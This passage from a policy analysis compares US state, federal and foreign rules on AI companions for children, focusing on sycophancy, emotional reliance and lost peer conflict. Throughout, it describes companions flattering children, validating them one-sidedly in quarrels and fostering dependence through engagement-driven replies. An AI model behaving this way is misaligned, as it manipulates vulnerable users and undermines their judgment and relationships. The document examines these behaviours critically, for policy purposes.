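| Emotional reliance | Bans encouraging self-isolation | Requires measures against encouraging reliance | 3 and 4 |
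| Time | No limit | One hour a session and two hours a day by default | 4: companions replace time with peers |
| Memory | Bans using older personal information | Off by default | 3 |
| Harm to other people | No rule | Requires measures against encouraging severe emotional harm | None directly |

Neither law affects the first premise, that quarrels with peers teach morality, or the fifth, that nothing else makes up for losing those quarrels, because both depend on a child's life apart from AI companions.

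California's time limits address only the hours children lose to companions. The 12-year-old who spends ten minutes at bedtime telling a companion about her friend is well within the two-hour daily limit, but she may still never have the conversation she needed. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, the conversations that made adults less satisfied with other people would probably have fit within the limits too. A child who reaches two hours can also switch to another company's chatbot, because the limit applies to each company separately.

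### The repeated secret under both laws

The validating companion in the previous section told the girl that a real friend would give her the chance to explain, and that it was "always here" if she wanted to talk. New York's attorney general could call this reply sycophantic and argue that "always here" implies a relationship. In California, "always here" might count as encouraging reliance. The rest of the reply takes the girl's side completely, but it may still comply with California's law because it contains no praise.

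The other companion asked what the week had been like for her friend. New York restricts unprompted questions about the *user's* emotions, so this question seems lawful there. Both states seem to allow such questions, but neither requires a companion to ask them or to suggest that she speak to her friend.

New York's ban on opinions is harder to reconcile with the developmental worry. The law would forbid the companion from writing "I think you owe her an apology" because that is a personal opinion, even if it is a good one. Companies could comply by having the companion say that many people would see repeating a secret as a breach of trust, or ask the user what she would want in her friend's place. But they might also make their companions vaguer, and users may take a vague reply as approval. Although the ban is meant to make companions less like friends, it could leave some children with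 less disagreement than before.

The ban could still help if it leads companies to make companions that ask questions instead of giving verdicts, because the girl would then have to do more of the reasoning herself rather than obey a new authority.

The memory rules may make a companion flatter a child less, because it remembers less about her, but they can also stop it from following up on what she says. If a girl tells a New York companion on Monday that she will apologise, it can't ask on Tuesday whether she did. New York's law makes no exception for parents who want this follow-up, whereas parents in California can turn memory back on.

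### What happened to "excessively sycophantic"

California's legislators considered a broader rule against chatbots agreeing with users. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, a June 2026 version of the bill would have required measures against "excessively sycophantic" responses. It defined a sycophantic response as one that validates a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement. Such a response was excessive if it was likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice.

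The final act replaces both definitions with the narrower rules on praise, emotional reliance, romantic interest and claims of special understanding. These are easier to apply because a prosecutor can look for excessive praise in a transcript. The earlier wording would also have required evidence about engagement, perhaps from the company's internal tests, and about the effect on the child's decisions.

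But the earlier wording came closer to the problem researchers have measured, because a model can validate someone without praising them. A reply in neutral, academic-sounding language could make a girl less willing to apologise even if it contained no flattery a prosecutor could cite.

Even the earlier wording had a gap. It covered validation of "preferences or desires" but didn't mention beliefs, so a company could have argued that it didn't apply to agreeing with the girl's belief that she did nothing wrong.

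### Harm that builds slowly

Adam's Law requires companies to assess and reduce the risk of "covered harm". Psychological or emotional harm counts only if using the companion causes it and it is severe and reasonably foreseeable, judged by its effect on a reasonable child.

A gradual loss of social learning would hardly qualify as severe psychological harm. A boy might take his quarrels to an AI companion from age 12 and at 16 still be unable to apologise without making excuses. Few people would call that severe, and he would find it very hard to show that the companion caused it, since many 16-year-olds who have never used one also apologise badly. He may not even be unhappy, because much of the harm falls on his friends.

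The law lets a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, sue the company. For emotional harm, they have to show serious emotional distress. The boy's friends can't sue under this provision. Public prosecutors can act without proving that anyone was harmed if a company takes no reasonable measures against excessive praise. The penalties are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

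The June version might also have produced better evidence. Unlike the final act, it would have required companies to assess how risks differ between age groups and developmental stages, and would have created a way for researchers to study anonymised data from audits. Under the final act, companies must still describe how they tested for covered harms, and independent auditors must check their compliance, in most cases by January 2029. But companies with annual revenue below $500 million, probably including most makers of specialised companion apps, are exempt from audits until 2032.

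### The other states

All twelve laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. All except Rhode Island's law and New York's older one also include protections for minors, such as limits on sexual content, on rewards for prolonged use and on encouraging emotional dependence. Nine of the twelve take effect in 2027.

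Connecticut's law is unusually strict. It forbids companies to offer minors a companion if the company could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions, so taking precautions may not be enough. Colorado and Georgia require companies to make reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages. Washington bans "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors. Among the earlier state laws, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) marks only Washington's as addressing sycophancy.

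The laws also differ in how they define companions. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) sorts the definitions into three main types, based on what a chatbot can do, how it behaves, or what its maker designed or marketed it for. None of these depends on how a particular child uses the chatbot, which a company can't easily predict. Laws that depend on marketing would miss much of what children confide in general-purpose chatbots.

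Very young children are more likely to encounter AI in a toy. In 2026, New York's legislature passed a five-year moratorium on AI-enabled children's toys so that a task force could study how they affect development. MultiState reported in June that Governor Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on the bills passed that session. If she signs the moratorium, it would protect the age group that Grindal worries about most, and the study could provide some of the missing evidence on that group.

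State attorneys general can also act without new laws. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to AI companies, calling sycophantic outputs "dark patterns", or designs that undermine users' choices. They asked the companies to test for sycophancy before releasing models, train the people who rate answers to recognise it, and keep revenue decisions separate from safety decisions. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

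### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

Congress has not settled on an approach. The House of Representatives has passed the KIDS Act, a package that includes rules for chatbots that interact with minors. In August 2026, a Senate committee advanced four child-safety bills of its own. Several senators consider the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

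The CHATBOT Act, which had passed a Senate committee by late August, would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) explains that the SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June, responds partly to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support. The GUARD Act would go furthest by barring companies from providing companions to minors. This ban would also remove any help that companions give to children with nobody else to talk to.

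In mid-November, senators still hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). A draft federal bill would override state AI laws and could weaken or cancel those in New York and California (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, began a study of AI companions in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test for harm to children and how they profit from engagement. Their answers could show whether any of them tracks what happens to young users' friendships.

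### Rules outside the United States

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age in ways that distort their behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It would be hard to show that slow effects on friendship meet that threshold, as it would be in California. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, or 13 with parental consent.

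Britain's Online Safety Act mainly governs services where users share content with each other or search the web. It therefore covers chatbots that users create and share, but may not cover private conversations with an AI companion. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots, although very little of what worries developmental psychologists is illegal content.

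Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 also focus on acute dangers. They require companion services to keep sexual material and content encouraging self-harm away from children.

China has proposed the rule closest to the fourth premise. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft measures that would forbid companies to make replacing social interaction a design goal. The measures would also require a guardian's consent before a minor uses AI for emotional companionship, and a reminder after two hours of continuous use. A rule about design goals could be harder to enforce than one about what companions do, because few companies would admit that they aim to replace social interaction.

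### Guidance for parents and schools

The American Psychological Association's 2025 health advisory on AI and adolescents covers friendship more than most of the laws do. The association asks developers to ensure that simulated relationships don't displace or interfere with real ones, and asks schools to teach pupils how AI works and where it goes wrong. In its guidance on AI and children, updated in December 2025, UNICEF mainly addresses governments and companies, asking them to design and regulate AI with children's development and well-being in mind.

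Both are broad, and a parent whose daughter has fallen out with a friend needs something more specific. Hoffman's research suggests asking how the friend feels, and the parent could also ask what the chatbot advised. A school that already teaches peer mediation could have pupils compare a chatbot's answers to each side of a quarrel.

California's law relies heavily on parents, since only they can loosen the default settings. An advantage over optional controls is that the limits also apply to teenagers who use a chatbot without their parents' knowledge.

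### Vague terms

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI, told LaCasse that New York's terms are broad and partly undefined. She finds it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), which opposed an earlier version of the bill on behalf of New York employers, gives the example of an AI tutor telling a pupil, "I think you did a great job on that answer." The signed law has no general exemption for education, though it exempts some research and technical tools that can't discuss other topics.

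Research on sycophancy supports this objection. If validation counts as sycophancy, the four popular apps that Klem and Peters tested would probably break New York's law constantly. But tactful wording can also raise validation scores, so a regulator who relied on them could penalize a companion for its tact even when it disagreed with the user.

The attorney general can issue regulations to clarify the law's terms, and could adopt a better test, such as whether a chatbot tells both sides of a quarrel that they are right. That test would cover a companion that excuses a child's behavior in a quarrel, but not a tutor that praises a correct answer. But the law takes effect two months after Hochul signed it, which leaves companies little time to adapt to any new rules.

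### Age checks and lost benefits

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that legislators are repeating mistakes they made with social media. In Ambrose's view, age checks force companies to collect more personal data, and broad restrictions cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers better parental controls and a setting on each device that tells apps when the user is a child. The report also advises against regulating time limits and scapegoating sycophancy.

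The concern about privacy applies more to New York, where a company must check an adult's age before its chatbot can offer that adult an opinion. The law reduces the intrusion by requiring companies to offer a method that either doesn't use government identification or keeps the user anonymous to them, and to delete the information afterwards. California's approach is closer to what Ambrose wants. From 2027, parents there will be able to set an age range on a child's device, and apps will receive that range but not the child's identity. A company that doesn't want to check ages can apply the protections to everyone.

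The loss of benefits is harder to judge, because it depends on how companies respond. Some may build a more restrained companion for minors, while others may decide that excluding minors is cheaper. Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2025 because he thought it could unintentionally lead to a total ban. A child with plenty of friends would lose little from being excluded, but a teenager with nobody to confide in could lose the only place where he is asked about his day. He might also switch to a less careful service that ignores the law.

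### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts have only begun to decide how far it protects what chatbots write. The Assembly committee's analysis sets out both sides. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that AI has no free-speech rights of its own, but that restricting it could still violate people's rights. In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that protection may weaken as a system's choices become less closely tied to human choices. On the other side, Eugene Volokh and his co-authors point out that when a small group carefully shapes a model to reflect its own views, the model's output may well express the group's ideas.

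A Florida judge rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence in 2025 and let a lawsuit over a teenager's death proceed, but the parties later settled. The committee's staff concluded that California could regulate companions, and added that the bill mostly covered abhorrent content that an adult could be liable for saying to a child.

That reasoning works for encouraging self-harm but not for flattery, because an adult can lawfully tell a 12-year-old that she did nothing wrong and that her friend is being unfair, and many do. New York's bans on flattery and opinions may be the most vulnerable to a legal challenge because they depend on what the companion says and cover speech that is usually harmless. Time limits and default settings may be easier to defend because they apply whatever the companion says, although a court could still ask whether they restrict young people's access to information.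 These rules may also do the least to limit how much companions agree with children.
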